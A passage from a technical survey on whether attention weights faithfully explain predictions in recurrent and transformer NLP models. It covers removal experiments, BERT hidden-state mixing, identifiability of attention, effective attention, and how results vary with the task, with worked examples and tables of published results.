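This gradient measures how much the probability would rise if a hidden state received slightly more weight, whereas the gradient importance in Jain and Wallace's experiments concerns changes to the words. In a two-class model where positive scores favour the predicted class, the gradient is $\hat{y}(1-\hat{y})\,s_t$, where $\hat{y}$ is the probability of that class. Ordering by gradient therefore ranks the positions by their scores, regardless of how much attention each one has. Ordering by the product of gradient and attention weight ranks them by their contributions, $\alpha_t s_t$.

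An invented example with four positions shows how the orderings can differ:

| Position | Attention weight | Position score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.7, so the model predicts the positive class with a probability of 0.67. Attention order starts with A. Because A was evidence against the prediction, removing it raises the probability to 0.86. Removing B next lowers it to 0.66, and the decision flips only after C is removed too. Gradient order and product order both start with B. Removing B first leaves an average of −0.29, so the decision flips after a single removal.

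In Serrano and Smith's models, attention order often flipped the decision sooner than random order, but in many cases it needed far more removals than the two orderings that use gradients. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, gradient order needed fewer removals than attention order for more than half of the documents. In all 16, gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many documents as attention order was. The product order was often slightly better than gradient order.

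Ranking positions by gradient works better than ranking them by attention over several removals, but often worse for the first. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the position with the highest gradient flipped fewer decisions than removing the most-attended one. In the flat recurrent model on IMDB, for example, removing the top position flipped 11.0% of decisions when ranked by gradient, 14.6% by attention and 18.5% by their product. A position with a high gradient but a tiny attention weight has little effect when removed alone. Over several removals, gradient order keeps taking away support for the predicted class, while attention order removes evidence both for and against it, so the average may barely change.

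The orderings disagree about major positions as well as minor ones. For most models, the total attention weight removed before the decision flipped was roughly 0.25 or more lower in gradient and product order than in attention order. So the complaint that Kendall's tau mostly reflects unimportant words doesn't apply here.

A fair objection to the comparison is that flipping a decision requires removing evidence *for* it, while attention weights have no sign and so don't distinguish evidence for a decision from evidence against it. Serrano and Smith acknowledged that their definition of importance was strict, and that attention might instead pick out the hidden states that push hardest towards any class. On that definition, position A in the example could deserve its high rank. Their tests also cover only text classification, and they considered decision flips too coarse a signal for translation,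 where almost any change could alter the output.

Under all four orderings, the decision often flipped very late. For several combinations of model and ordering, the median share of positions removed was at or near 100%. If the decision had not flipped with one position left, Serrano and Smith replaced the weighted sum with a vector of zeros, and they excluded the document if the decision still did not flip. The flat models weigh hundreds of words, so a decision that holds until nearly all of them are gone cannot depend on a few hidden states, and most of the hidden states must support it by themselves.

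### How a word's signal spreads

A recurrent encoder can produce exactly this situation. Take the review "it was a dull film", in which only "dull" has any sentiment, with a value of −3. Suppose that each half of the encoder carries a single number and halves it at every step:

$$l_t = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\, l_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r_{t+1}$$

where $x_t$ is the value of word $t$, $l_t$ is the left-to-right number and $r_t$ the right-to-left one. If the classifier adds the two numbers, the position scores are:

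| Word | Left to right | Right to left | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|
| it | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| was | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| a | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| dull | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| film | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

All five hidden states now favour "negative". With an attention weight of 0.6 on "dull" and 0.1 on each of the others, the average score is −4.0 and the probability of "positive" is 0.02. If we remove the hidden state at "dull", the average of the rest is −1.0 and the probability is 0.26, so the model still predicts "negative". Removing the hidden states in any other order doesn't flip the decision either, because every remaining hidden state carries some of the signal from "dull".

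Deleting the word "dull" itself makes all the scores 0, so their average is also 0 and the probability is 0.5. The whole decision therefore depends on that word, even though removing the hidden state at its position does not change the decision. Without an encoder, the two operations would have the same effect, because only the hidden state at "dull" would have a nonzero score, and removing it would also leave the probability at 0.5.

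Real recurrent encoders carry hundreds of numbers and learn how much of each to keep, so the signal need not fade so regularly. Serrano and Smith mention a machine translation finding that attention was systematically off by one position because the encoder had shifted the words' signals.

Comparing their three encoders tests this explanation. A convolutional encoder can spread a word's signal over no more than five hidden states, and a model without an encoder cannot spread it at all. If spreading is the reason for the late flips, decisions should flip soonest without an encoder and latest with a recurrent one. In the flat models, decisions did flip much sooner with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and sooner still with no encoder. The hierarchical models showed the same pattern more weakly, probably because a document has so few sentences that a sentence's near neighbours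 make up much of it.

The single-removal tests mostly agree. This table gives the share of documents in which removing the most-attended position flipped the decision.

| Dataset | Flat, recurrent | Flat, convolutional | Flat, no encoder | Hierarchical, recurrent | Hierarchical, convolutional | Hierarchical, no encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.3% | 7.2% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 4.5% | 20.7% |
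| IMDB | 14.6% | 17.5% | 27.9% | 14.4% | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Amazon | 7.9% | 8.1% | 27.3% | 10.3% | 17.5% | 39.6% |
| Yelp | 8.3% | 12.9% | 15.5% | 10.4% | 14.4% | 26.4% |

On the review datasets, the flips are least common with a recurrent encoder, more common with a convolutional one, and most common with no encoder. Yahoo Answers does not follow this pattern, perhaps because its topics have clear keywords, such as "basketball", and a question may contain several.

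Spreading probably explains only part of the difference. Models without encoders were also less accurate, by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points, and random removals mostly flipped their decisions sooner too. Serrano and Smith took this as a sign that these models' decisions are more brittle in general. Still, attention improved relative to gradients. Without an encoder, ordering by attention was generally at least as good as ordering by gradient, although ordering by the product of the two often still did better.

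Meister and colleagues measured the spreading directly in their retrained models. They used gradients to estimate how much each word affected the size of each hidden state, then computed how evenly that influence was distributed. Their measure, normalised entropy, is 0 if a single word has all the influence and 1 if all words have equal influence. For BiLSTMs it averaged 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. These averages correspond to about 40 words sharing the influence equally in a typical 179-word IMDB review, and about 15 in a 19-word SST sentence.

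Small transformers had values between 0.48 and 0.76, so their hidden states also mix many words. *Staying True to Your Word* addresses this by changing the training so that each hidden state stays closer to its own word.

### What BERT's hidden states keep of their own word

In larger transformers the mixing happens repeatedly, because each layer's attention combines the hidden states of the layer below. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, studied this in the 12-layer version of BERT, a widely used transformer from Google. They asked whether the original word can still be identified from a hidden state, and how much of that state comes from the word.

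To test whether a hidden state can still be matched to its input token, they ran 408 sentence pairs through BERT, 21,723 tokens in all. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) For each layer, they trained a linear function to recover the input vector at a position from the hidden state there, then checked whether the closest input vector in the same text was the one at that position. Random guessing would succeed 1.7% of the time. At the last layer, the function identified 93% of the tokens.

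The input vectors also encode each token's position, which could have made this task easier, but Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of the positional information after its third layer. Hidden states also represent token identity differently as depth increases. A function trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70% of the tokens in the last two layers.

To measure the mixing, they computed how sensitive each hidden state is to each input token. The contribution of token $i$ to the hidden state $e_j^l$ at position $j$ in layer $l$ is

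$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

so the contributions to each hidden state add up to 1.

| After layer | Median contribution of the token at the same position | Hidden states to which another token contributes most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By the last layer, nearly 90% of a typical hidden state's sensitivity is to other tokens, mostly nearby ones. The token at the same position still has about six times the share it would have if all 58 tokens in an average text contributed equally, and it is the largest single contributor in 70% of cases. It contributes more when it is a noun, verb or adjective than when it is a preposition or determiner.

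The marker that BERT places at the start of every text is an important exception to the local pattern. It has no meaning of its own, and classifiers built on BERT base their decision on its final hidden state. In Brunner and colleagues' sentence pairs, this state drew mainly on the tokens around the boundary between the two sentences.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, estimated much less mixing. They split the output of each attention block into a part from the hidden state at the same position and a part from all the others. Judging by the attention weights alone, 97% of the output would come from other positions. But each block also adds its input back to its output, and the input vectors are much larger than the ones attention produces. When they included this addition and the normalisation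 step after it, the other positions' share in BERT averaged only 19% per block.

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. The 19% is an average for single blocks, and mixing accumulates over twelve of them. The methods also add up context differently. Brunner and colleagues sum the sizes of the other tokens' contributions, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors first, so that opposing ones cancel, and then measure the total. Suppose that a position's own vector has length 25 and that 57 other vectors of length 1 point in unrelated directions. By the first method, the other vectors contribute 57, so the position's own share is 25/82, or 30%. By the second, they add up to a vector of length about 7.5, so the context's share is 7.5/32.5, or 23%. A single layer could therefore produce figures close to both papers' results.

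Kobayashi and colleagues' result is a different problem for heatmaps of raw attention, because it shows that the weights greatly overstate how much a layer takes from other positions.

A word can be easy to identify from its hidden state even when that state doesn't stand for the word. In the review "it was a dull film", suppose the hidden state at "film" has one part that records the word and another that carries a sentiment of −1.5, all of which came from "dull". A trained function could identify the word as "film" every time, but the classifier uses the sentiment. Brunner and colleagues' experiments show what a hidden state contains. The classifier may use only a small part of that content, and the experiments don't measure which part it uses for a particular decision or which words that part came from.

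*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, different prompts almost always lead to different hidden states, and it gives an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from those states. The hidden state at the last token therefore encodes the whole prompt. Because it identifies every word in the prompt, the fact that it identifies the word at its own position is no reason to label it with that word.

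In a decoder-only model, a hidden state may even come to resemble a different word, because the model starts with the current token at each position and has to end with a prediction of the next one. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden states with the model's vocabulary at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Up to about layer 17 of 26, the hidden states matched the current token more often than the next one, and after that they matched the next one more often. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar shift at different depths.

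In one passage containing the words "musical chord into", the hidden state at "chord" resembled "chord" in the early layers and "into" from layer 18 onwards. A heatmap of a late layer would still show that position's attention weight over the word "chord".

### Heavily weighted positions that oppose the prediction

Position A in the earlier four-position example had the highest attention weight, and removing it made the model more confident. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens in trained models. They took the input $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight (ignoring its sign), removed it and computed the change in the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

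$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If the explanation gives $x^*$ a positive weight, it treats $x^*$ as supporting evidence, so removing $x^*$ should lower the model's confidence and $\Delta C$ should be positive. A mismatch in sign counts as a violation. Because attention weights are never negative, attention fails the test whenever removing the most-attended input raises the model's confidence.

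Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods, eight model designs and nine datasets, two of which consist of questions about images. They averaged the results over three kinds of removal: deleting the input, replacing it with a blank and setting its attention to zero. In the non-transformer models, attention failed the test in 31% of cases and random scores failed in 42.5%. In the two transformers, which answered questions about images, attention from the last layer failed in 45% of cases, almost as often as random scores (47%).

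Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients lowered the failure rate to 7% outside transformers and 29% in them. For three datasets, Liu and colleagues also separated the gradient's sign from its size:

| Explanation weight | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 (questions about images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
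| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

They concluded that an explanation needs to be able to show direction. The second row supports this well. Multiplying by the sign leaves the top position unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from labelling that position as evidence for or against. But the missing sign is only part of the problem. Multiplying by the size of the gradient keeps every weight positive, yet it works at least as well as the sign on all three datasets, and much better on AG News. Attention often selects a position with little effect, where the direction may be close to random, and multiplying by the gradient's size favours positions that matter more.

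One of their examples is a Yelp review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model rates it negative, and raw attention gives both phrases positive weights, so a reader of the heatmap could think "good service" was a reason for the negative rating.

The exact failure rates depend on the test's design, which counts any rise in confidence as a violation, however small. Removing a word can also produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. Liu and colleagues used three kinds of removal to reduce this second problem and accepted that some error remains. Comparing attention with random scores is more informative because the same problems affect both. In that comparison, attention outside transformers gives some indication of which inputs support the prediction, while last-layer attention in the two image-question transformers gives almost none.

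## Can different attention weights in a transformer give exactly the same output?

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give exactly the same output if the text has more tokens than a value vector has numbers. In BERT, that means any text of more than about 64 tokens. The whole output of the attention head stays the same at every position, so nothing later in the model changes either. In Jain and Wallace's classifiers, by contrast, different weights could give the same prediction because the classifier reduces the weighted sum to a single score.

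### The proof

For a text of $n$ tokens, a head computes an $n$-by-$n$ matrix $A$, and row $i$ of $A$ holds the attention weights that position $i$ uses. The head averages the value vectors, which are the rows of $V$, and a learned matrix $H$ maps the result back to the model's full width. The order of these steps makes no difference, so we can apply $H$ to the value vectors first and call the result $T$:

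$$AVH = AT, \qquad T = VH$$

Each row of $T$ is what one position would contribute if it had a weight of 1.

A value vector has $d_v$ numbers, so at most $d_v$ rows of $T$ can be linearly independent. If $n$ is larger than $d_v$, some rows are combinations of others, and there is a list of numbers $\tilde{a}$, not all zero, for which $\tilde{a}T = 0$. Adding it to a row $a$ of attention weights changes nothing:

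$$(a + \tilde{a})T = aT + \tilde{a}T = aT$$

All such lists together form the left null space of $T$, which has at least $n - d_v$ dimensions.

The new weights must also sum to 1 and be non-negative. They sum to 1 if the entries of $\tilde{a}$ sum to 0. This condition uses up one dimension and leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$. Non-negativity is easy to satisfy because softmax never outputs exactly 0, so every weight can fall a little. If $\tilde{a}$ would push a weight below 0, we multiply it by a small enough number $\lambda$:

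$$\lambda \le \min_{i:\,\tilde{a}_i < 0} \frac{a_i}{-\tilde{a}_i}$$

When nearly all the attention is on one token, the weights on most other tokens are close to 0, so $\lambda$ may have to be tiny. The proof therefore shows that alternative weights exist, but not that they would look different from the originals in a heatmap.

Here is a small case with three tokens and value vectors of one number each. Let $T$ have the rows 0, 1 and 2. Then

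$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 \\ 1.0 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.5 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.05 & 0.4 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row on the right is the matching row on the left plus a multiple of $(1, -2, 1)$, the only direction in which the weights can change without changing their sum or the output. The first position's largest weight moves from the first token to the second, and the second position no longer gives its own token more weight than the others.

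A BERT head has $d_v = 64$ and can read up to 512 tokens. At that length, each row of weights can vary in at least $512 - 64 - 1 = 447$ dimensions without changing the output. Over all 512 rows, that is at least 228,864 of the 261,632 dimensions in which the weights can vary while each row still sums to 1.

### Could the model have produced the other weights?

Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them. For longer texts it doesn't, because different weights can give the same output, just as different pairs of numbers can add up to 10. Their proof doesn't show that the model could have attended differently to the same text, since a trained model computes exactly one set of weights for a given text.

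A model with other query and key matrices might have done so. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. Queries and keys have only $d_k$ numbers each, so the matrix of scores before softmax has a rank of at most $d_k$, which rules out many attention matrices. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) had proved a related limit in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*. If the keys have at least as many numbers as the text has tokens, and the tokens' vectors are linearly independent, then for any attention matrix with positive entries, some choice of parameters produces it. With shorter keys, no choice of parameters produces some of these matrices.

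To test how much this matters, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB reviews, with keys and values of 64 numbers each. They took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and, for each one, built 1,000 random alternative sets of attention weights that satisfied Brunner and colleagues' conditions. All of these alternatives would have needed keys longer than 64 numbers. The researchers concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests, and that shorter keys make them more identifiable.

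The experiment can't show that no alternative passes, however, because queries and keys can produce only a tiny fraction of the alternatives, and random draws will almost always miss them. We can estimate how many dimensions these producible alternatives have by counting adjustable numbers. In a 512-token text, the queries and keys contain 65,536 numbers, but some changes to them don't affect the weights. For example, adding the same vector to every key raises all the scores in a row equally, which softmax ignores. Excluding such changes leaves 61,376 adjustable numbers. Keeping the head's output fixed imposes at most $512 \times 64 = 32{,}768$ conditions, so there should generally be at least 28,608 dimensions of alternatives that queries and keys can produce, an eighth of the original 228,864 dimensions.

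The same count supports Bhardwaj and colleagues' point about shorter keys. With 33 numbers per key instead of 64, there are only 32,670 adjustable numbers, too few to guarantee that other attention weights can give exactly the same output.

### Matching the output on every text

The alternative attention weights described so far only have to reproduce the output on one text. Researchers later examined whether two models can have different attention weights and still give the same output on every possible input. For simple models, this is almost never possible.

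Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, proved that a single softmax attention head's outputs on all inputs of a fixed length of two or more tokens determine its value matrix and its score matrix (the product of the query and key matrices). The only exception is a head whose output is always zero. They conjectured the same for almost all stacks of single-head layers, and Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proved it for softmax, with the value matrices of all layers combined into one. For one layer with several heads, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that the outputs on all inputs of three tokens are enough to determine these matrices, once heads with identical score matrices are merged.

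Konda's method shows why many inputs reveal what one input hides. Consider a head that reads two tokens, each a single number, and passes their values on unchanged. The score between tokens $x_a$ and $x_b$ is $M x_a x_b$, where $M$ is the only unknown. If the tokens are $m + \varepsilon$ and $m - \varepsilon$, the average of the two outputs is approximately

$$m + \varepsilon^2 m M$$

With tokens of 1.1 and 0.9, an average output of 1.02 therefore implies that $M$ is about 2. We can then use $M$ to calculate the attention weights on every input.

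These results assume that the outputs are known exactly, and in deeper models small errors in the outputs can make the calculation badly wrong. The head in the example turns 1.1 and 0.9 into two numbers only about 0.004 apart. If a second layer takes those numbers as input, changing that layer's parameter from 0 to 2 changes the final average by less than 0.00001. In one of Konda's experiments, the only unknown was a parameter of the last layer. Random noise in the output with a standard deviation of about $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ caused a typical error of 0.5% in the estimate, and noise a thousand times larger caused an error of 131%.

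The theorems don't rule out adversaries like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, which had to match another model's predictions only approximately and on a finite set of texts. Konda's theorem also omits the other parts of a real transformer, including the step that adds each layer's input back to its output. That step can stop the tokens from becoming so similar. Konda leaves open how common the problem is in trained networks.

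### An architecture with unique weights

Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed two changes to the transformer. The first shortens the keys, so the model can produce fewer alternative attention weights. The second removes the null space by giving each value vector at least as many numbers as the text has tokens. A standard transformer can't easily do this because it joins the outputs of its heads end to end, so eight heads that share 512 numbers get 64 each. In the modified version, every head has value vectors of 512 numbers, and the model adds the heads' outputs together.

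In a trained model of this kind, the null space stayed empty for IMDB reviews of up to about 380 tokens, compared with 64 in the standard version. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that it fell short of the theoretical 512 because longer texts contain more words with related meanings, so some vectors become combinations of others.

They compared the accuracy of the two versions on ten text classification datasets, with keys of 1 to 256 numbers. The table shows the results for five of the datasets.

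| Dataset | Standard, key size 1 | Standard, key size 64 | Added heads, key size 1 | Added heads, key size 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.884 | 0.803 | 0.888 | 0.877 |
| SST (three classes) | 0.643 | 0.574 | 0.599 | 0.592 |
| SNLI | 0.675 | 0.659 | 0.683 | 0.663 |
| AG News | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.902 | 0.901 |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.695 | 0.616 | 0.697 | 0.688 |

The modified version performs about as well as the standard one when keys are short and better when they are long, although its larger value vectors also give it more parameters. Surprisingly, the standard version does best when each key is a single number. The models had one layer and were trained from scratch. The result suggests that the tasks required little from attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found much the same when they made the weights uniform.

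Short keys probably hurt performance more on harder tasks. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports that transformers cannot learn to fit a regression from examples in their input unless each head is nearly as large as the input vectors. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues raised the number of heads in the large version of BERT from 8 to 32, which cut each head from 128 numbers to 32, accuracy on MNLI fell slightly, from 85.0% to 84.4%. They recommended making the head size equal to the length of the text so that a head can express any attention pattern. If the value vectors grow too, this change can make the weights identifiable.

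Even unique weights would still belong to hidden states, not to words.

### Removing the part that has no effect

Brunner and colleagues left the model alone and proposed to correct the heatmap. Any row of weights $a$ splits into a part inside the left null space of $T$ and a part at right angles to it. The first part contributes nothing to the output, so they subtract it and call the remainder effective attention:

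$$A^{\perp} = A - \text{Projection}_{LN(T)}(A)$$

where $LN(T)$ is the left null space. All attention matrices that give the same output for the same $T$ have the same effective attention. In the three-token example, the first row of either matrix becomes $(0, 0.14, 0.28)$, which still gives $0.14 + 2 \times 0.28 = 0.7$. The first token had a weight of 0.5 in one matrix and 0.4 in the other, but its effective attention is 0 because its row of $T$ is 0.

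Something similar seems to happen in BERT. Its input includes a separator token that marks the end of each sentence or passage, and many heads in the middle layers give this token most of their attention. When Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, the peak at the separator disappeared, as did a sharp peak at full stops and commas in the last few layers. Earlier researchers had suspected that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. This fits a 2020 finding by Kobayashi and colleagues that frequent tokens often get high attention weights but have small value vectors, so they add little to the output. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) builds on that finding.

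For texts of fewer than 64 tokens, effective and raw attention were identical, and the correlation between them fell as the texts got longer.

Effective attention is harder to read than attention weights because its entries can be negative and need not sum to 1. If the first token's row of $T$ were $-1$ instead of 0, the effective attention for $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ would be about $(-0.03, 0.03, 0.07)$. Brunner and colleagues thought the signs might be useful information, but didn't test this.

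Effective attention is the smallest vector that reproduces the head's output, but that doesn't make it a more accurate record of what the head did. Suppose "dull" and "boring" have identical rows in $T$ and the head gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.1. Their effective attention is equal because shifting weight between them doesn't change the output. But a small change to the value vector of "dull" would move the output six times as much as the same change to "boring", which only the raw weights show.

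### What effective attention reveals in BERT

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested the idea on more data. They fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks and compared raw and effective attention using an image classifier that Kovaleva and colleagues built in 2019 to sort attention maps by visual pattern. Vertical stripes mostly mean attention to the separator and the marker at the start of the text, and blocks mean attention within one sentence of a pair. The table shows the share of maps with each pattern, where "stripes" includes maps with both stripes and a diagonal.

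| Task | Stripes, raw | Stripes, effective | Blocks, raw | Blocks, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 43% | 14% | 5% | 33% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 47% | 17% | 3% | 26% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 43% | 9% | 5% | 29% |
| SST-2 | 18% | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 37% | 14% | 4% | 36% |

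On the four tasks with pairs of texts, blocks largely replaced the stripes. In the last layer, the separator also no longer dominated on any task except SST-2, and nouns, verbs and pronouns received more attention. Attention to the start marker hardly changed, although Brunner and colleagues had seen it disappear in the one head they examined closely. Sun and Marasović recommended effective attention for studying transformers, but it takes roughly twice the computing time.

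The results for short texts need some caution. Sun and Marasović treated every input as 128 tokens long, the maximum, regardless of the text's actual length. The MRPC pairs that Brunner and colleagues used had 58 tokens on average, and a text that short has no null space of its own. Much of the change on MRPC therefore presumably comes from the padding that fills short texts up to 128 tokens, so it is weak evidence about how the model used the words. The pattern classifier was also trained on raw attention maps, so it may be less reliable on maps with negative entries.

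### "Efficient" attention

Naim and Asher wanted a correction that keeps the weights a proper distribution. They argue that a faithful explanation must support statements such as "had the attention been different, the prediction would have been different", which fail whenever other weights give the same output. Their efficient attention subtracts only the part of $A$ that changes neither the output nor the sum of each row, so the rows still sum to 1.

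They also claim to prove that the result is never negative, but the three-token example contradicts this. For the weights $(0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$, the part to subtract is a multiple of $(1, -2, 1)$, and the efficient attention is

$$(0.9, 0.05, 0.05) - \tfrac{0.85}{6}\,(1, -2, 1) \approx (0.758,\; 0.333,\; -0.092)$$

The mistake is in the induction step. The proof is correct for two tokens. For a longer text, it sets one token aside and applies the result to the rest, but the result requires weights that sum to 1, and the remaining weights may not. Here the first two weights sum to 1.09. Efficient attention therefore fixes only one of the two defects of effective attention.

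Naim and Asher ran their experiments on classifiers of Wiegreffe and Pinter's design, not on transformers. Replacing the raw weights with efficient ones changed the predictions by only 0.02 to 0.03 (root mean square), as expected. They also report that a model and its trained adversary have nearly the same efficient attention, which would mean that the two heatmaps differ only in ways that don't affect the output. This doesn't follow from their theorem, which compares different weights on the same hidden states, because the adversary has its own encoder. For short texts, the theorem implies the opposite. A 19-word SST sentence has far fewer positions than a hidden state has dimensions, so the efficient weights are normally identical to the raw ones, and any difference between the two models' raw weights should remain.

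In their last test, they replaced each weight $a$ with $1 - a$ and found that the predictions changed. For an IMDB review of 179 words, the new weights sum to 178 instead of 1, so the classifier receives a vector far larger than any it saw in training, and that alone could change its predictions.

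## Does the answer change with the task and the architecture?

Models depend on attention far more in some tasks than in others. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, concluded that attention weights explain predictions when a model reads a pair of texts or writes a translation, but not when it classifies a single text. Their experiments provide clear evidence of where models need attention, but much less evidence about whether the most heavily weighted words are responsible for the predictions.

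### Single texts, text pairs and translation

Vashishth and colleagues trained recurrent models much like Jain and Wallace's and replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights, random weights, or a shuffled version of the learned ones. They tried equal and random weights both throughout training and only at test time, and shuffled weights only at test time.

The table shows the change in accuracy, or in BLEU for the two English-German translation datasets at the bottom. It omits random weights because they gave almost the same results as uniform ones.

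| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform, training and testing | Uniform, testing only | Shuffled, testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
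| bAbI, one fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| bAbI, two facts | 95.8 | −47.4 | −60.4 | −68.3 |
| bAbI, three facts | 92.8 | −48.4 | −62.1 | −66.7 |
| Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

Training with uniform weights lowered scores by at most one point on single texts, in line with Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline, but by 27 to 48 points on text pairs. Changing the weights of an already trained model lowered scores by 5 to 8 points on IMDB and Yelp, similar to what Tutek and Šnajder found when they made the weights uniform after training.

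### Is attention over a single text only a gate?

Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast with a short proof. A gate is a part of a network that multiplies a value by a number computed from the same input, and so controls how much of the value passes through:

$$h(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If $f$ leaves the hidden states unchanged, $g$ is the attention scoring function and softmax replaces $\sigma$, the result is attention over a single text. They conclude that such weights are not really attention and therefore don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. With two texts, the scores for one text also depend on the other, so they argue that the reduction fails.

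Calling the weights a gate doesn't settle whether they explain anything. In the toy review "a dull film", a gate that gives "dull" 0.67 and "a" 0.09 still shows how much of each hidden state enters the sum. The contrast with text pairs also disappears for any individual prediction. The pair model scores position $i$ of the first text as

$$e_i = c^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i^x + W_2 q)$$

where $h_i^x$ is the hidden state there and $q$ is the final hidden state of the second text. Once the model has read the second text, $W_2 q$ is a fixed vector and plays the same role as $b$ in the single-text formula. If being a gate disqualified the weights for a film review, it would disqualify them for any particular question about a story too.

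How widely the evidence is spread probably matters more than the number of texts. The discharge summaries in the diabetes data are also single texts, but their attention weights were hard to rearrange when the outcome depended on a few telltale words.

### What the drop on SNLI measures

The largest drops on text pairs have a simpler cause. In the basic pair model, two separate encoders read the two texts, and the classifier receives only

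$$h_\alpha = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i^x$$

The hidden states $h_i^x$ come from the first text alone. The second text affects the result only through the weights $\alpha_i$. If every weight is $1/T$, the second text has no effect, and the model has to predict whether one sentence follows from the other using only the first text.

The accuracy figures confirm this. With uniform weights, the SNLI model scores $75.7 - 41.8 = 33.9\%$. The test set's three classes are nearly equal in size, so always choosing the most common one would score about 34%. A second version of the model, in which the encoder for the second sentence starts from the final state of the first, also falls to 33.9%. The 41.8-point drop therefore measures the value of reading the second sentence at all. A model that also passed the second sentence directly to its classifier might lose far less, but Vashishth and colleagues didn't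 test one.

This design also makes the weights a strange kind of explanation. Suppose the first sentence is "A man sleeps on a bench", and the second is either "The man is resting" or "The man is running". A person would probably give "sleeps" as the reason for both answers. But if the model put all its attention on "sleeps" both times, the classifier would receive the same vector and give the same answer. The model can give different answers only if its attention weights over the first sentence differ.

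The weights must therefore partly encode the answer. In an extreme case, the model could attend to "man" whenever the second sentence follows from the first and to "bench" whenever it contradicts it. Making the weights uniform or shuffling them would then ruin the model's accuracy, even though neither word would be the reason for its answer. Bai and colleagues warned about weights that carry extra information to later parts of a model, and the warning applies here because this model can use the second sentence only through the weights. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the SNLI model's attention works this way.

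Translation is a fairer test because, even with uniform weights, the decoder, which writes the translation, still receives the average of the source hidden states and keeps a record of what it has written. Training with uniform weights lowered the BLEU score by about a third on Multi30k, a set of image captions (from 31.3 to 20.9), and by more than two thirds on News Commentary (from 12.6 to 3.9). So translation seems to require the model to select different source words at different steps. But translation quality doesn't show whether the most heavily weighted source word is the one being translated.

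### Do the weights point to the right words?

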